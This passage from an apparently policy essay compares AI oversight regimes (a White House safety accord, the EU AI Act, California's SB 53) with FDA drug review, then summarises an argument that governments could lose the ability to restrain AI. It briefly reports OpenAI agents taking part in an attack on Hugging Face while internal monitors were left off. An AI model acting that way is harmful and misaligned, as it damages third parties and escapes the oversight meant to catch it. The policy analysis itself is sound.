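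The fourth American response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release.
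2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The structure is sensible, and the second layer addresses a failure that had just happened at OpenAI, where staff left monitors switched off. But the accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and his administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply. The accord also doesn't specify what result would stop a training run, so a company could follow all four layers without slowing down.

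The third layer depends heavily on who chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose.

This is the clearest case of political choice deciding the outcome. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, described as an adviser to Trump in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), said the companies were "accepting responsibility". If the president had wanted enforcement, capacity would have been the next obstacle, because the US centre's whole budget, divided among the signatories, comes to less than $1.7 million each.

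Stronger arrangements may follow. The accord mentions possible "laws or regulations", and the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force to put it into practice. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such an organisation, which can fine members and expel them from the business because federal law requires brokers to join and a government agency supervises it. An AI version without that backing would be another voluntary arrangement.

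### Europe and California

In February, Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it. Duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

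Developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office in stages. They must notify it when they expect a model's training to exceed 10^25 computing operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes "systemic risk". The code of practice then calls for a safety framework and, by the time the model goes on sale, a report on its tests and safeguards. Developers must also report serious incidents. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

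A developer can launch a model without anyone's approval as soon as it judges that it has met its duties, and the AI Office has to find any problems afterwards. Under the code, the report on a model may arrive up to 15 business days (about three weeks) late if the developer is acting in good faith. Google released four models in seven weeks last autumn, or one about every 16 days. At that pace, a company could release its next model before the report on the last one was due.

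The early notice is more promising because it reaches the AI Office during training, when a government still has time to ask questions. To use it, the office needs staff who can understand the answers. METR employs about 30 people to study roughly one family of risks, those from autonomous agents, while the AI Office has to cover those and many others. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that incident reports depend on showing a causal link to the model. That link can be hard to show when an agent has used other companies' tools and passed work to other agents.

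Four months is too short to judge the AI Office by its fines, since a case against a large company can take years. So far the EU seems to lack the capacity to use its considerable legal power quickly.

A lack of capacity has already delayed another part of the Act. Companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as software for schools or courts, were waiting for technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished. In June the EU postponed these companies' duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and the missing standards were a key reason. Politics also played a part, since the Commission could have written its own specifications. Still, a shortage of experts slowed the law while the technology carried on, which is the reverse of the descriptive reading of the oversight claim.

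California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and they must give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators chose to require disclosure and gave no official the power to hold back a model, so California could not use this law to delay a release even if it hired many more engineers.

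SB 53 may also miss important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic could still count as a large developer because of its other models, but it wouldn't have to file the reports required only for models above the threshold, even for a better model trained with less compute. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is less likely to miss such models.

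A reporting law depends on the company recognising an incident quickly, so the 15-day deadline would not necessarily have helped with OpenAI's agents either. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days after its own security alert. An earlier report would have had to come from the team that noticed some of the agents' activity in late May. But the law defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly as one involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, and nobody had been hurt in May.

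Even these duties may not last. Roll Call reports that Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a federal framework that would override many state AI laws and add safety provisions for frontier models.

### What more reviewers did for drug approval

Nobody can legally sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so a shortage of reviewers delays the product. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews, and in return the agency accepted deadlines.

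Congress's auditors reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (General Accounting Office, 2002) that the FDA had increased its reviewers by 77% in eight years. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Other things also changed in those years, including the review deadlines. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared staffing with review times in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) and concluded that the number of staff mattered more than whether fees or taxes paid for them.

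It is harder to say whether faster approvals harmed patients. The auditors found that 3.10% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference is roughly one extra withdrawal for every 270 drugs, which could easily be due to chance.

Setting deadlines for regulators looks riskier than giving them more staff. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and withdrawals are so rare that the estimate was imprecise. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000–310,000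 years of life, compared with an extreme upper bound of about 56,000 lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. Both findings can be true, because the programme could do more good than harm overall even if hurried decisions made some approvals worse.

Suppose AI models needed approval before release from an agency with 30 testers, who each work 250 days a year, and a thorough review took 600 days of one person's work. The team could finish one review every 20 working days, or 12.5 a year. If companies submitted ten models a year, the agency would keep up. If they submitted 20, the backlog would grow by 7.5 models a year, and each year would add 150 working days to the wait. With 60 testers, the agency could review 25 models a year and the backlog would disappear. When submissions exceeded the agency's capacity, the number of reviewers would limit how quickly models could be released, as it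 did for drugs. If Google kept up last autumn's pace all year, it alone would release about 23 models.

Under a voluntary scheme with a 30-day window, the same shortage makes tests less thorough but doesn't delay the release of models. For now, more money for the US centre would therefore probably improve what the government knows about the models without changing how fast companies release them.

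Compulsory approval also gives companies a reason to want enough reviewers. Drug companies accepted the fees because they were losing sales while applications waited. AI companies don't lose sales when a voluntary review is slow, so they have less reason to pay for a fast one. However, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because an AI company can use an unapproved model for its own research, while a medicine awaiting approval goes unused. A rule that controlled only sales might even widen the gap between the models companies have and the models the public knows about. To limit the pace of development, approval would have to cover training or internal use, as Amodei's outline for legislation does.

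### Whether governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments that hesitate now might not be able to act later. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, examines what would make it impossible to restrain AI even if major governments agreed that they should.

Barnett starts from a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and restrict research that would make the ban easier to evade. Rival states would verify one another's compliance. People could go on using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous. Barnett also applies that term to models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor.

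The plan concentrates on training because training is hard to hide. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch far more machines, and smaller ones.

Barnett describes 15 ways of losing the option and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

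| What goes wrong | How it happens | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware escapes control | Smuggling, stockpiling and ordinary sales spread chips to places nobody tracks | With difficulty |
| Computing limits stop working | Better algorithms let small clusters train dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model exists | Copies survive, or someone releases or steals the weights | Almost impossible |
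| Politics closes the door | The economy depends on AI, companies lobby, or states refuse inspections | Varies from reversible to difficult |

Better algorithms are the easiest of these to measure. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing needed for a given ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then after two years at the slow rate, developers could train an equally capable one in the same time on about 11,000 chips, which is still a large data centre. At the fast rate, they would need about 28. A government could wait several years to respond at the slow rate but hardly at all at the fast rate, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

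The difficulty of deleting a model is a stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on a forecast. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Normal training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a company deleted them all, it could not prove that to a rival government. The Commerce Department was able to withdraw Anthropic's models in June because Anthropic held the weights and ran the service. It could not have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

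Barnett says that no clear sign will mark the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to tell in advance that a training run will produce a model able to automate AI research. He concludes that governments should act early. But the lack of a clear sign would be a reason to act at any date, even when the danger is remote. His conclusion therefore also depends on the precautions being a small burden, and he does say that the burden of his would be relatively small today.

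That is more convincing for some of his proposals than for others. He wants governments to:

- find existing stocks of AI chips, enforce export controls, and require new chips to carry tamper-resistant trackers that confirm their location;
- keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places;
- fund ways of telling from a chip's activity whether it is training a model or just running one;
- make developers report capabilities, incidents and hardware, and protect employees who speak up;
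- begin talks with rival powers about sharing such information.

Reporting and research would cost little. Limits on direct chip sales to small buyers, which Barnett also suggests, would make universities and start-ups somewhat less independent, since they would have to rent computing from large providers. Trackers on new chips wouldn't find the ones that smugglers have already moved. A system for locating every advanced chip would also be a powerful tool for a government that wanted to use it for purposes other than safety.

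International inspection is the hardest part politically. Barnett cites as a precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and AI chips have so many civilian uses that each side would have to open much of its economy to the other's inspectors. He accepts that today's leaders are unlikely to agree.

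Much of the monitoring at home would be less demanding. As one option, Barnett suggests stationing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with at least two at each nuclear power plant. Twelve inspectors, two for each of the accord's six signatories, would cost about $3.2 million a year at the middle of METR's salary range, roughly a third of what the US centre receives now. The government could afford them, but no federal law requires the companies to let them in.
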